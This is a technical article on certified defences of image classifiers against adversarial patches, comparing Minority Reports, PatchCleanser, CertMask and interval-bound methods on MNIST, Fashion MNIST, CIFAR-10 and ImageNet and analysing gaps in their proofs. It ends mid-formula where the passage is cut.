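An attacker with the control granted in the proof could defeat the defence on any image by placing the patch in a corner. Suppose the inner model is certain of the true class at every mask position, and the patch lies in the top-left corner. Only the mask at (0, 0) covers it, and the prediction from that mask belongs to only one block. The attacker changes the other eight predictions in the block to the same wrong class with full confidence. The untouched prediction gives this class its lowest score, so the rule drops that score, averages the other eight, and votes for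 the wrong class. The attacker controls every prediction in all the other blocks, so those vote for it too, and the defence returns the wrong class without an alarm. Under the simpler unanimity rule, the corner entry would abstain, but the attacker would still win.

Read strictly, the argument does not certify any image against a patch that can be placed anywhere. It does give a guarantee against patches that stay at least two pixels from every edge. The guarantee can also extend to placements with six covering masks if τ is 0.75 or lower and the six scores for the true class add up to at least 8τ.

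This is a gap in the proof, and a real attacker might not be able to exploit it. The copies in the corner block that don't fully cover the patch still hide much of it. But at τ = 0.9, the attacker can keep that block from voting for the true class by bringing the class's score to zero in two of the nine copies. The rule drops one of the zeros, and the other limits the average to 7/8 = 0.875, which is below τ. In the two copies best suited to this, 16 and 13 of the patch's 25 pixels are visible. The attacker also has to remove the true class's votes from the neighbouring blocks, where more of the patch is exposed, and this may be feasible on some images.

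The gap is deduced from the wording and grid sizes in the *Minority Reports* preprint. It affects the reported results only if the program that produced them also kept every mask inside the image.

### Letting the masks overhang

A defender can close the gap by letting the masks extend up to two pixels past the edge. On a 28×28 image, a mask can then start at any row and column from −2 to 23. A patch in the top-left corner now has nine covering masks, which start in rows −2 to 0 and columns −2 to 0. Only the part of a mask inside the image hides pixels, and it still replaces them with a fixed value, so the attacker cannot influence a prediction made with the patch fully covered.

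There are now 26 mask positions along each axis, so the inner model has to classify 676 copies instead of 484, about 40% more. The voting grid grows to 24×24, with one entry for each of the 576 placements. For CIFAR-10, the number of copies rises by a third, from 676 to 900, and the voting grid has one entry for each of the 784 placements.

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) handle edges similarly in *CertMask*, a later defence in which several masks must cover every possible patch. They wrap any part of a mask that runs past the edge of the image round to the opposite side, which they say avoids "coverage gaps at the edges". In Minority Reports, wrapping would produce 28 mask positions along each axis of an MNIST image, or 784 copies, and some masks would hide parts of two opposite sides at once. Letting masks overhang without wrapping needs fewer copies and hides less of the image.

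Another option is to keep the masks inside the image and change the voting rule. Even when the patch is in a corner, one mask covers all of it, which is all the general condition in *CrossCert* requires. A rule that acts on single predictions, as in PatchGuard++, therefore has no gap at the edges. But one confident mistake on a clean image is then enough to raise a false alarm, which the 3×3 blocks were meant to prevent.

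Adding overhanging masks while keeping the same inner model cannot raise certified accuracy, because a certificate then requires all the original votes and some additional ones. Any drop would probably be small, because each overhanging mask hides only part of what one of the original masks hides. An inner model that was right with the larger area hidden will usually be right with the smaller area hidden.

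## What fraction of CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST and MNIST images was certified?

Against 5×5 patches, McCoyd and colleagues certified between 44% and 78% of CIFAR-10 images, between 42% and 84% of Fashion MNIST images, and between 64% and 95% of MNIST images. The ranges are wide because the fraction certified depends on the threshold τ. Settings that certify more images also reject more of the ordinary ones.

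### The experiment

In each trial, McCoyd and colleagues held out a random tenth of the standard training set for validation, trained the inner model on the rest, and measured the defence on the held-out images. The validation sets contained 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 of the 60,000 for each of the other two datasets. They ran four trials per dataset, each with a new random split, and used 7×7 masks and one-pixel steps throughout.

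McCoyd and colleagues report three settings for each dataset but do not list the τ values they used. The last column of the table is certified accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is the share of correctly handled images that have a certificate.

| Dataset | Inner model on unmasked images | Setting | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified share of correctly handled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
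| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | Low τ | 78.8% | 77.6% | 98% |
| | | Middle τ | 90.6% | 62.1% | 69% |
| | | High τ | 92.4% | 43.8% | 47% |
| Fashion MNIST | 93.8% | Low τ | 85.4% | 84.3% | 99% |
| | | Middle τ | 93.0% | 69.4% | 75% |
| | | High τ | 93.9% | 42.0% | 45% |
| MNIST | 99.6% | Low τ | 95.1% | 94.9% | 99.8% |
| | | Middle τ | 99.0% | 75.8% | 77% |
| | | High τ | 99.4% | 64.2% | 65% |

The results varied little between trials. For clean accuracy, the standard deviation was 0.2–0.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.2–0.4 on Fashion MNIST and at most 0.1 on MNIST. For certified accuracy, it was 0.5–1.1, 0.2–0.6 and 0.1–0.5 points, respectively. At high τ, the defence barely lowers clean accuracy. On Fashion MNIST, its clean accuracy was 0.1 points above the inner model's, a difference well within the variation between trials.

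### What happens when the defender lowers τ

Lowering τ turns some abstentions into votes without changing existing votes. A block with an average confidence of 0.93 in "cat" votes for "cat" at τ = 0.9 and still does at τ = 0.7. (Below 9/16, two classes can qualify, and existing votes stay the same if the block votes for the class with the higher average.) An image with a full grid of correct votes therefore keeps its certificate when τ falls, and an image that already triggers an alarm still triggers it.

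The outcome changes only for images that the defence labels correctly but cannot certify. Their voting grids contain votes for the true class and at least one abstention. If all the abstentions become votes for the true class, the image is certified. If even one becomes a vote for another class, the grid contains two classes and the defence raises a false alarm. It cannot return a wrong label without an alarm, because the votes for the true class remain.

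Out of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the defence at high τ labels 924 correctly and certifies 438 of them, which leaves 486 correct but uncertified. At low τ, it labels 788 correctly and certifies 776. If the two rows come from the same trained networks, as seems likely, then lowering τ gave about 338 of the 486 images a certificate, turned 136 into false alarms, and left 12 correct but uncertified. This count leaves out any images whose grids contained no votes at high τ, which are probably rare.

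At low τ there are hardly any abstentions, so almost every image is either certified or misclassified. If there were none at all, clean and certified accuracy would be equal. On MNIST they differ by only 0.2 points.

Lowering τ from high to middle loses far fewer correct answers per added certificate than lowering it from middle to low. Per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the first step adds 183 certificates and loses 18 correct answers, while the second adds 155 and loses 118. On Fashion MNIST, the first step adds 274 certificates and loses 9 correct answers, and the second adds 149 and loses 76. On MNIST, the first adds 116 and loses 4, and the second adds 191 and loses 39. Unless false alarms do almost no harm, the middle setting looks like the best compromise on all three datasets.

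McCoyd and colleagues do not report how many of the defence's errors were wrong labels and how many were false alarms. *Background and Occlusion Defenses Against Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Patches* gives the only published figure, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% for the CIFAR-10 setting that certifies 43.8% of images. The defence fails on 7.6% of clean images at that setting, so nearly all of those failures must be wrong labels, mostly on images that the inner model misclassifies anyway.

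The false-alarm rate must be far higher at low τ. The 0.2% of images that raise alarms at high τ still do, and at least another 13.6% change from a correct answer to an alarm. The rate is therefore at least 13.8%, and at most 21.2%, which is the share of all clean images that the defence gets wrong at this setting. If one image in a thousand carried a patch, the defence would raise at least 138 false alarms for each real attack, compared with about two at high τ. By the same reasoning, the false-alarm rate at low τ is at least 8.5% on Fashion MNIST and 4.3% on MNIST.

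### Why a certified fraction needs its clean accuracy

The same defence certifies 43.8% or 77.6% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on how it is configured. McCoyd and colleagues put the lower figure in their main text because it comes with almost the full accuracy of their inner model. With the configuration that gives the higher figure, the defence fails on a fifth of ordinary images.

The share of correctly classified images that are certified can also mislead. A program that answers "cat" for every image has a clean accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common. No patch can change its answer, so 100% of the images it labels correctly are certified, even though it is useless as a classifier.

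At high τ, the certified fraction is slightly larger on CIFAR-10 than on Fashion MNIST, but at the middle and low settings it is about seven percentage points larger on Fashion MNIST.

A fair comparison between two defences has to match their clean accuracy. On MNIST, McCoyd and colleagues compare the 64.2% certified by Minority Reports with the 62.0% that Chiang and colleagues had certified using interval arithmetic, but clean accuracy was 99.4% for Minority Reports and 92.9% for the interval method. At low τ, Minority Reports has a clean accuracy of 95.1%, much closer to the interval method's, and certifies 94.9%. Even then, the interval method guarantees the right answer, whereas Minority Reports may raise an alarm instead.

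Chong Xiang and colleagues found the same trade-off on ImageNet, which has larger images and many more classes, when they reimplemented Minority Reports for *PatchCleanser*. With patches covering 2% of the image, Minority Reports certified about 60% of images at a clean accuracy of around 84%, and up to 74.3% at a lower clean accuracy.

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen considerably since 2020. For patches covering 2.0–2.4% of the image, recent results range from the 80.9% that Zhou and colleagues measured for PatchCURE in 2026 to the 96.4% that Lyu and colleagues report for CertMask, both with clean accuracy above 98%. Both defences aim to return the correct label without raising an alarm. They also enlarge the images to 224×224 pixels and use far bigger networks than the SimpNet model of 2020, so the improvement is not due to the masking methods alone.

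### What the percentages prove

For each certified image, the result is a proof and involves no probability, apart from the possible gap near the edges of the image.

Images without a certificate may still be robust. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so on CIFAR-10 at high τ it lies between the certified 43.8% and the clean 92.4%. The defence could therefore be much more robust than the certificates show. McCoyd and colleagues report no attacks on the defended classifier; such attacks might have lowered the upper limit.

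At low τ, true robustness lies between 77.6% and 78.8%, so the worst-case assumption underestimates it by at most 1.2 percentage points. On MNIST, the gap is at most 0.2 points. Better proofs could improve these results only slightly, and larger gains would require an inner model that makes fewer mistakes on masked images.

The percentages are only estimates for images outside the experiment. If McCoyd and colleagues had drawn a different 5,000 images, a certified accuracy near 43.8% would typically have shifted by about 0.7 points. They observed variation of 0.5–1.1 points on CIFAR-10, which is about what the choice of images would produce, with perhaps a little more from retraining the network each time. A certificate also applies only to the trained network it was computed for. Retraining may change some of the images that are certified, even if the overall fraction barely changes.

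The estimates also come from validation images rather than each dataset's standard test set of 10,000 images. If researchers use validation images to choose settings, results on those images tend to be slightly too high. McCoyd and colleagues do not say whether they did so. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, give some idea of how large the effect might be. They chose the settings of a different certified defence on 5,000 images and then tested it on another 5,000. Certified accuracy fell from 53.2% to 52.4% on MNIST and from 58.1% to 57.6% on CIFAR-10. These drops could be due to chance, and they are far smaller than the effect of changing τ.

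McCoyd and colleagues reached only 92.5% accuracy with SimpNet on CIFAR-10, below its published 94.0%, because they had not reproduced every detail of its training. This may have lowered their CIFAR-10 results, and they expected their defence to improve once they had reproduced the remaining details.

### Other results on MNIST and Fashion MNIST

Most later work on patch certificates has moved to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The closest comparison on MNIST is still Levine and Feizi's paper, which appeared at about the same time as *Minority Reports*. Their network classifies each image 28 times, each time from a different strip two pixels wide with the rest of the image blanked out, and the class with the most votes wins. A 5×5 patch touches only six strips, so it cannot change the result if the winning class has a large enough lead.

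This method certified 52.4% of MNIST test images against 5×5 patches, with a clean accuracy of 96.5%. It guarantees the right answer with no alarm, which is harder to achieve and probably explains much of the gap between its result and the 94.9% of Minority Reports. Wider strips made the network more accurate, but the patch could then overlap more of the strips. With strips nine pixels wide, clean accuracy on the validation images was 98.8%, but certified accuracy was only 8.2%.

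Levine and Feizi's method certified a larger fraction of images on CIFAR-10 (57.6%) than on MNIST, although MNIST is usually the easier dataset. They suggest this is because a strip of an MNIST image is often completely black and contains no information, whereas a strip of a photograph always contains some. Letting the network abstain on strips without information raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22.2% to 53.2% but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Minority Reports does not have this problem because a 7×7 mask rarely hides a whole digit.

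Other studies on MNIST give the attacker different powers. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image, and the same pixels throughout the training data. They divide the pixels among many small models, so that each altered pixel can affect only one model's vote. The median guarantee on MNIST was 12 pixels. They note that a defence against scattered pixels also protects against patches. A 12-pixel guarantee covers a 3×3 patch (nine pixels), but not a 4×4 patch (16) or a 5×5 patch (25).

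Network verification researchers try to prove that an ordinary network is safe without adding a defence. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021) looked for ways to do this with less computation. They first proved that an MNIST image was safe when every pixel changed by up to a fifth of the brightness range. Then they computed which values a 2×2 patch could produce inside the network. In 86.6% of sampled cases, by the fifth layer these values fell within the range already proved safe, so the patch needed no further proof. They sampled two placements for each of 1,000 images, so this is a rate per placement. The share of images that are safe at all 729 placements could be much lower.

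*OccRob* (2023) verified MNIST networks against blocks of 2×2 and 5×5 pixels. The blocks are patch-sized, but the method limits how far the pixels inside them can change, and the tests covered only the first 30 images of the dataset.

The highest recent figure for handwritten digits is 91%, reported by Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (November 2026). This is the share of tested images they verified on a network trained to resist attacks, while earlier verification methods managed at most 70%. They divide the image into fixed, non-overlapping blocks and let the attacker change up to k of them. They then solve one optimisation problem that covers every choice of blocks, instead of checking the placements one by one.

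This attacker is also weaker than the one in *Minority Reports*. Within each block, the sum of the squared pixel changes may not exceed ε². With brightness running from 0 to 1, a 5×5 patch with arbitrary content would need ε = 5, and k = 4 because it could straddle four blocks. The method can in principle handle such an attacker, but the bounds would be much looser, and the 91% figure does not apply to it.

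The three results from 2020 appear to be the only published certificates against patches for Fashion MNIST. The closest later work is *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024). It verified networks for all three datasets against changes to a few pixels anywhere in the image, far fewer than the 25 in a 5×5 patch.

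## Can a defence guarantee the right answer instead of an alarm?

On a certified image, Minority Reports guarantees that any patch will produce either the right label or an alarm, but the attacker can often choose which. In *PatchCleanser*, Chong Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can force such a defence to raise an alarm every time. This is far easier than making it return a wrong label, because the attacker only needs one block of the prediction grid to vote for a second class, and a patch that fools an undefended network will often do that. A sticker on a road sign could then set off an alarm in every passing car that used the defence, and a driverless car would have nobody to read the sign instead.

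An alarm is useful when somebody can take over. Xiang and Mittal give the example of a car that alerts its driver and returns control. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated patch attacks and found that timely driver intervention was important for preventing accidents. Automated safety mechanisms also helped, although some interventions conflicted with one another. An alarm that comes too late for the driver to react would be worth much less.

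The value of an alarm also depends on what the attacker wants. In their 2025 paper on certified detection, Zhou and colleagues describe a checkpoint that uses face recognition and inspects people less closely if the system raises no alarm. An alarm doesn't help a criminal who wears a sticker to pass as somebody else, because it brings closer inspection. But somebody who wants to stop traffic could do so by forcing alarms.

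Certified recovery rules out the alarm as well. In the notation used earlier for certified detection, it requires that

g(x′) = g(x), with no alarm, for every x′ in A(x).

An image with certified recovery also has certified detection, because no allowed patch can change its label at all.

### Why one round of masking is not enough

Masking produces at least one prediction that the patch doesn't affect, as long as some mask covers the whole patch. To recover the right label, the defence has to identify that prediction.

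A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose an image is a strip of ten pixels, numbered 0 to 9, and the only classes are "cat" and "dog". The attacker may change any two neighbouring pixels. The defender has three masks, each four pixels long. Mask A hides pixels 0–3, B hides pixels 3–6, and C hides pixels 6–9. Every possible patch lies entirely under exactly one mask.

Suppose a strip shows a cat, and the classifier labels it correctly under each mask. The attacker then patches pixels 4 and 5. Mask B covers the patch, so the prediction under B is still "cat". As in the Minority Reports proof, we assume that the attacker fully controls the other two predictions. The attacker changes both to "dog", so the labels for masks A, B and C are now dog, cat and dog.

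Now suppose a strip shows a dog and the attacker patches pixels 0 and 1. Mask A covers the patch, and the classifier predicts "dog". The attacker changes the prediction under B to "cat" and leaves the prediction under C as "dog". The labels are again dog, cat, dog.

Any rule that uses only these three labels gives the same answer for both strips, so it is wrong about one of them. Confidence scores would not help, since this attacker could match them too. A detector can avoid this by raising an alarm in both cases.

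The same argument applies to full-sized images whenever two patch placements have no single mask that covers both, as is normally true of opposite corners. It does not rule out every defence that classifies each copy only once. In Levine and Feizi's strip method, most predictions are unaffected by the patch, whereas with masks the unaffected predictions may be a tiny minority.

In the cat-and-dog example, one more prediction, with masks A and B applied together, would show which label is right. Together the masks hide the patch in both cases and leave only original pixels visible. If the classifier can still recognise the animal from those pixels, it predicts "cat" for the first strip and "dog" for the second. PatchCleanser uses two-mask predictions like this one.

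### A set of masks that covers every patch

PatchCleanser needs a covering mask set, which means that every allowed patch must lie wholly under at least one mask. If P is a grid with ones inside the patch and M is a grid with ones under the mask, the condition is:

for every allowed P, there is an M in the set such that P ⊙ M = P.

The masks need not move one pixel at a time. Suppose they are m pixels wide and start s pixels apart. The last mask that starts at or before the patch's first pixel starts at most s − 1 pixels before it. It therefore covers a patch of width p if

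m ≥ p + s − 1.

A final mask placed flush with the far edge of the image closes any gap there. The same rule applies to rows and columns.

The defender can therefore choose between many small masks and fewer large ones. By default, *PatchCleanser* uses six positions along each axis, or 36 masks in total. For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image, the masks start 33 pixels apart and measure 64×64 pixels, so each hides about 8% of the image. Because the proof needs only one mask to cover each patch, it avoids the gap near the edges that affects the proof for Minority Reports.

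### The double-masking algorithm

The algorithm has up to two rounds and can return a label at three points:

1. Classify one copy of the image for each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, find the most common label. Take each mask that gave a different label, keep it in place, and add every mask in the set in turn. If all the resulting two-mask predictions agree, return their label.
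3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

The second round includes applying the first mask again, which leaves the masked image unchanged. If all the two-mask predictions agree, they must therefore match the label predicted with the first mask alone.

On a clean image, the algorithm usually stops after the first round. On a patched image, a mask that covers the patch should pass the second-round test, because the additional masks hide only original pixels. If a mask leaves some of the patch visible, it should fail, because one of the additional masks will cover the patch and restore the true label.

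To certify an image x with true label y, the defender checks that the classifier f is right for every pair of masks:

f((1 − M₁) ⊙ (1 − M₂) ⊙ x) = y for every M₁ and M₂ in the set.

Chong Xiang and colleagues call this two-mask correctness. The two masks may be the same, so the condition also requires every single-mask prediction to be right.

### Why the algorithm cannot return a wrong label

Suppose an image has two-mask correctness and the attacker adds a patch. Let M* be a mask that covers the whole patch. The patch cannot affect any prediction made with M* in place, with or without a second mask, so two-mask correctness guarantees that these predictions are right. The attacker may control all the other predictions.

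The algorithm cannot return a wrong label at the first point, because all the single-mask predictions would have to agree on that label, and the prediction under M* is correct.

It cannot do so at the second point either. Whichever mask the algorithm keeps in place, one of the masks it adds is M*, and the prediction with M* added is right. The two-mask predictions therefore cannot all agree on a wrong label.

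The algorithm cannot return a wrong label at the third point. To do so, the most common label in the first round would have to be wrong. M* gives the right label, so it would be one of the masks that disagree with the most common label. All the two-mask predictions that include M* are right, so M* would pass the test and the algorithm would return the right label at the second point.

The guarantee for certified images would hold with any first-round label as the default, because the proof doesn't require the default to be the most common label. The choice does affect images without a certificate, where the most common label is usually the best guess.

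The strip example has only two classes and three masks, so we can check every case. Suppose the strip shows a cat, has two-mask correctness, and carries a patch on pixels 4 and 5. The classifier always outputs "cat" under mask B, but the attacker chooses the labels under A and C.

| Under A | Under B | Under C | What the algorithm does | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | cat | All labels agree, so it stops. | cat |
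| dog | cat | cat | It tests A. Adding B gives "cat", so A fails and the most common label stands. | cat |
| cat | cat | dog | It tests C. Adding B gives "cat", so C fails and the most common label stands. | cat |
| dog | cat | dog | It tests B. Adding any mask gives "cat", so B passes. | cat |

The guarantee fails if the classifier gets even one two-mask prediction wrong. Suppose it mistakes the clean strip for a dog when A and B are both applied, because only three pixels remain visible. In the last row, adding A to B would then give "dog", so B would fail the test and the algorithm would return "dog".

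*PatchCleanser* also describes a shorter second round called challenger masking. It applies two masks that gave different labels at once, discards a mask whose label differs from the result, and repeats this until only one label remains. If the image has two-mask correctness, any prediction that includes M* is right, so the algorithm never discards M* in favour of a mask with a wrong label, and the certificate is the same as for double masking. Challenger masking has slightly lower clean accuracy, but its number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas double masking may have to try every pair.

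### What PatchCleanser achieved

With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser reached 98.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified 89.1% of images against patches covering 2.4% of the pixels. On ImageNet, it reached 83.9% clean accuracy and certified 62.1% of images against patches covering 2% of the pixels. It lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on both datasets. In the paper's comparison, the best earlier recovery defences certified 60.0% of images on CIFAR-10 and 26.0% on ImageNet.

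The CIFAR-10 figure is also well above the best one for Minority Reports, which was only for detection. But much of the improvement came from better networks. McCoyd and colleagues had trained a small network on CIFAR-10 alone, while Chong Xiang and colleagues took large networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs and trained them further on enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

Even with the same algorithm and proof, the share of CIFAR-10 images certified depended heavily on the network and its training. Training on masked images doubled that share for a ResNet. It raised the share from 62.0% to 78.0% for ResMLP, another type of network, and from 77.5% to 89.1% for the vision transformer.

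Chong Xiang and colleagues also tested the defence with patches they had optimised against the undefended transformer. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the defended classifier was right on 96.4% after an attack that tried one random placement, and on 93.7% after a longer attack that tried ten. It had certified 90.2% of the same images, so its true robust accuracy on them lies between 90.2% and 93.7%. On ImageNet, the range was 63.6% to 69.9%. An attack designed with the defence in mind might reduce the upper limits, but it could not reduce the lower limits, which are certified.

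### The price of recovery

Chong Xiang and colleagues certified 74.3% of ImageNet images with their own version of Minority Reports, about 12 percentage points more than PatchCleanser certified with the same masks.

Detection is easier to certify than recovery. An image with two-mask correctness also has the right label under every single mask, but an image that passes the single-mask test may fail when a second mask hides more of the object. A detector also rejects some clean images on which the masked predictions disagree, whereas PatchCleanser can still return the most common label. The detector's higher certified accuracy therefore came with lower clean accuracy. When the two defences had the same clean accuracy, they certified about the same share of images, so at that setting recovery removed the alarms with almost no loss of certified accuracy.

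### Does CertMask achieve recovery in one round?

In March 2026, Lyu and colleagues published CertMask in the AAAI proceedings. They claim that it achieves certified recovery with a single round of masking, and that its certified accuracy is up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's. This would be a large advance if the guarantee held.

CertMask requires every possible patch to be covered by at least k masks. For a patch of p×p pixels and masks of m×m pixels, in the paper's geometry, a mask covers the patch if the patch's centre lies within the mask's central (m − p)×(m − p) area. The defender therefore arranges the masks so that every possible patch centre lies in at least k of these areas. The main experiments use k = 6, with closely staggered masks.

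The classifier labels each masked copy once, and CertMask combines the labels as follows:

1. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree and one class appears exactly k times, return that class as the certified prediction.
3. Otherwise, return the most common class.

The second rule works if exactly k masks cover the patch and the attacker turns all the other predictions into the same wrong class. The true class then appears exactly k times.

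Lyu and colleagues report that CertMask, using a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, reaches 98.8% clean and 96.4% certified accuracy against patches covering 2.4% of the image. Against patches covering 0.4%, it reaches 99.0% and 97.7%. On ImageNet, it certified 75.5% of images against patches covering 2%, a 13.4-point gain over PatchCleanser. Both defences use the same three types of network and the same kind of training on masked images, so these cannot explain the gain.

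The guarantee fails against an attacker who controls every prediction whose mask leaves part of the patch visible. The strip example, where exactly one mask covers each patch (k = 1), shows this. In the second row of the table, the attacker changes only the label under A, which gives dog, cat, cat. PatchCleanser returns "cat", but CertMask's second rule returns "dog" as a certified prediction because "dog" appears exactly once.

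The attack works the same way for larger k. The attacker turns exactly k of the predictions within reach into one wrong class and leaves the rest unchanged. With many more than 2k masks, the true class appears far more than k times, and the rule returns the wrong class.

In a second attack, the attacker changes most of the predictions but leaves the true class as the prediction for the k unaffected copies and a few others. No class then appears exactly k times, so the defence returns the most common class, which is wrong. The defence can fail in the same way when more than k masks cover the patch, which a coverage condition of "at least k" allows.

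An ordinary patch might produce this pattern without being designed to. In the MNIST example described earlier, the inner model also gave the true class at some positions where the mask hid most but not all of the patch. CertMask's staggered masks produce many such partial overlaps. Lyu and colleagues report only clean and certified accuracy, so their results do not show how often real attacks would succeed.

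Of the paper's four theorems, one states when a mask covers a patch, two give lower limits on the number of masks, and the last shows that one way of arranging the masks uses at most twice the minimum number. None concerns the label that the defence returns, so they do not address these attacks. A different voting rule would not solve the problem, because every rule that relies only on single-mask predictions fails on the dog, cat, dog example.

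Lyu and colleagues do not state exactly how they decide that an image is certified, but their results suggest that they check whether the classifier is right under each mask on its own. For a vision transformer on ImageNet and patches covering 3% of the image, they certified 78.6% of images when they covered each placement once. Repeating the same masks six times left certified accuracy at 78.6% and clean accuracy at 82.0%. A single-mask check would produce exactly this result, because the network gives the same answer each time a mask is repeated. With staggered masks at k = 6, which add new positions where the classifier can fail, certified accuracy fell to 74.0%.

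If this is the check and the defence raises an alarm whenever the labels disagree, CertMask's figures are valid for certified detection. Zhou and colleagues call the condition "one-masking agreement" and use it to certify detection only. On CIFAR-10, such a detector would certify 96.4% of images, but its clean accuracy would also be 96.4% instead of 98.8%, because it would reject every clean image on which the labels disagreed. CertMask's 75.5% on ImageNet is also close to the 74.3% that Chong Xiang and colleagues measured for detection.

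CertMask is also advertised as faster because it avoids testing pairs of masks. But the number of predictions challenger masking needs also grows in proportion to the number of masks, and its recovery guarantee does hold.

In *MRCert*, from October 2026, Zhou and colleagues still treat PatchCURE, a two-mask method and faster successor to PatchCleanser, as the state of the art for recovery by masking. On ImageNet, they measured 81.4% clean accuracy and 53.4% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the pixels. They also added patches of this size to 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. PatchCURE correctly classified 91.0% of the CIFAR-10 images and 62.2% of the ImageNet images, although the undefended transformer had failed on nearly all of them.

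## Which other worst-case analyses bound the same attacker?

Minority Reports and PatchCleanser both rely on a mask that hides the whole patch. Interval bound propagation instead leaves the patch in the image and calculates how much it could change each number inside the network. Vote counting combines many predictions that each come from a small part of the image, so a patch can influence only some of them. Interval bound propagation and vote counting assume the same attacker as before and aim to return the right label without raising an alarm.

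### Interval bound propagation

Chiang and colleagues built their defence on interval bound propagation, a method that others had developed for attackers who change every pixel slightly. To check one placement, the defender gives every pixel a lower and an upper bound. Both bounds equal the pixel's actual value outside the patch, and inside it they are 0 and 1, the full range of brightness.

The defender then works through the network layer by layer. Suppose a layer computes Wx + b, where W is a grid of weights and b a list of constants, and suppose its inputs lie between l and u. The bounds on its outputs are

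upper bound = W · (u + l)/2 + |W| · (u − l)/2 + b

lower bound = W · (u + l)/2 − |W| · (u − l)/2 + b

where |W| contains the weights without their signs. The first term puts every input in the middle of its interval. The second is the largest possible deviation, which occurs when each input moves to whichever end pushes the output furthest. Between such layers, most networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A larger input to ReLU never gives a smaller output, so the defender can simply apply it to both bounds.

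The defender calculates a lower bound on the margin, which is the true class's score minus a rival's score. The defender repeats this for every patch placement and keeps the lowest bound for each rival. If all of these bounds are above zero, no patch at any placement can make a rival win.

### An example with two neurons

Suppose an image has only two pixels, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, and the attacker may replace either one. The network has two hidden neurons,

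h₁ = ReLU(2a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(b − a),

and two class scores,

cat = h₁ − h₂ and dog = 0.5h₁ + h₂.

On the clean image, h₁ is 1.8 and h₂ is 0, so "cat" wins by 1.8 to 0.9.

If the patch covers b, then b can be anything from 0 to 1. The first neuron lies between 1.6 and 2.6. The second neuron's input lies between −0.8 and 0.2, so its output after ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2. The score for "cat" is therefore at least 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4, and the score for "dog" is at most 1.3 + 0.2 = 1.5. These bounds overlap, so they don't prove which score is higher.

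Chiang and colleagues get a tighter result by merging the final subtraction into the last layer. The margin is

cat − dog = 0.5h₁ − 2h₂,

which is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. No value of b can make the network answer "dog".

The true minimum is 0.8, at b = 0. The bound is lower because it combines the lowest value of h₁, which requires b = 0, with the highest value of h₂, which requires b = 1. In effect, the analysis lets the attacker set each neuron separately to any value in its interval. In the Minority Reports proof, the attacker instead has full control over every prediction made with part of the patch visible.

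If the patch covers a instead, h₁ lies between 0.2 and 2.2 and h₂ between 0 and 0.2. The margin can then be as low as 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. This bound is exact, because an attacker who sets a to 0 gets a score of 0 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". The image receives no certificate, even though it is safe at the other placement.

### Training on all, random or guided placements

Interval bounds are usually too loose to certify much on an ordinary network, so Chiang and colleagues trained their networks to have tight bounds. Their training rewarded a high worst-case margin, rather than a high score for the true class as in normal training. Training on full-sized intervals from the start is unstable, so they began with zero-width intervals and widened them gradually over roughly the first 60% of training.

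Running all 784 placements of a 5×5 patch through the network for every CIFAR-10 training image is slow, but at most ten placements determine the worst margins, one for each class. To save time, Chiang and colleagues tried picking a few placements at random at each step. They also tried guided training, which uses another network to predict the margins at every placement and picks one likely bad placement for each class.

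The table gives averages over three small networks for 5×5 patches.

| Placements per training step | MNIST clean | MNIST certified | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-10 training, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.0% | 60.4% | 33.5% | 22.0% | 45.8 |
| 1 random | 96.9% | 24.1% | 43.6% | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| 10 random | 95.6% | 49.6% | 38.8% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| 10 guided | 95.0% | 53.1% | 37.9% | 18.8% | 3.7 |

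Training on more placements raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with ten random placements kept most of the certified accuracy with about a sixtieth of the training computation. These training shortcuts don't weaken the guarantee, because Chiang and colleagues still checked every placement when they certified an image.

These savings let them train a larger network, with 17 million parameters. They estimated that training it on all placements would take about 15 days. Training with 20 random placements per step took 15.4 hours and gave their best CIFAR-10 result, 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.3% certified accuracy. Guided training was slightly better on the small networks, but on this one its certified accuracy was slightly lower, at 29.6%.

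Chiang and colleagues describe their MNIST result, 92.9% clean and 62.0% certified accuracy, as an average over three networks. But in their detailed results, the three networks' certified accuracies are 59.6%, 59.7% and 62.0%, so the reported 62.0% matches the best network, which has a single hidden layer, rather than the average.

Making the same large network certifiable nearly halved its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is about 89% with normal training. Chiang and colleagues wrote that their defence was "unlikely to scale to ImageNet" in its current form.

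### Counting votes from narrow bands

Levine and Feizi's strip method, which an earlier section described for MNIST, runs the network on one narrow band of the image at a time and takes a vote across the bands. The proof assumes that the attacker controls every vote from a band that touches the patch and no others, so it doesn't have to follow the patch through the network.

On CIFAR-10, the bands are four columns wide. One band starts at each of the 32 columns, and the last three wrap round to the left edge. A 5×5 patch that starts in column a touches every band that starts between columns a − 3 and a + 4, which makes eight. In general, a patch of width m touches

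m + s − 1

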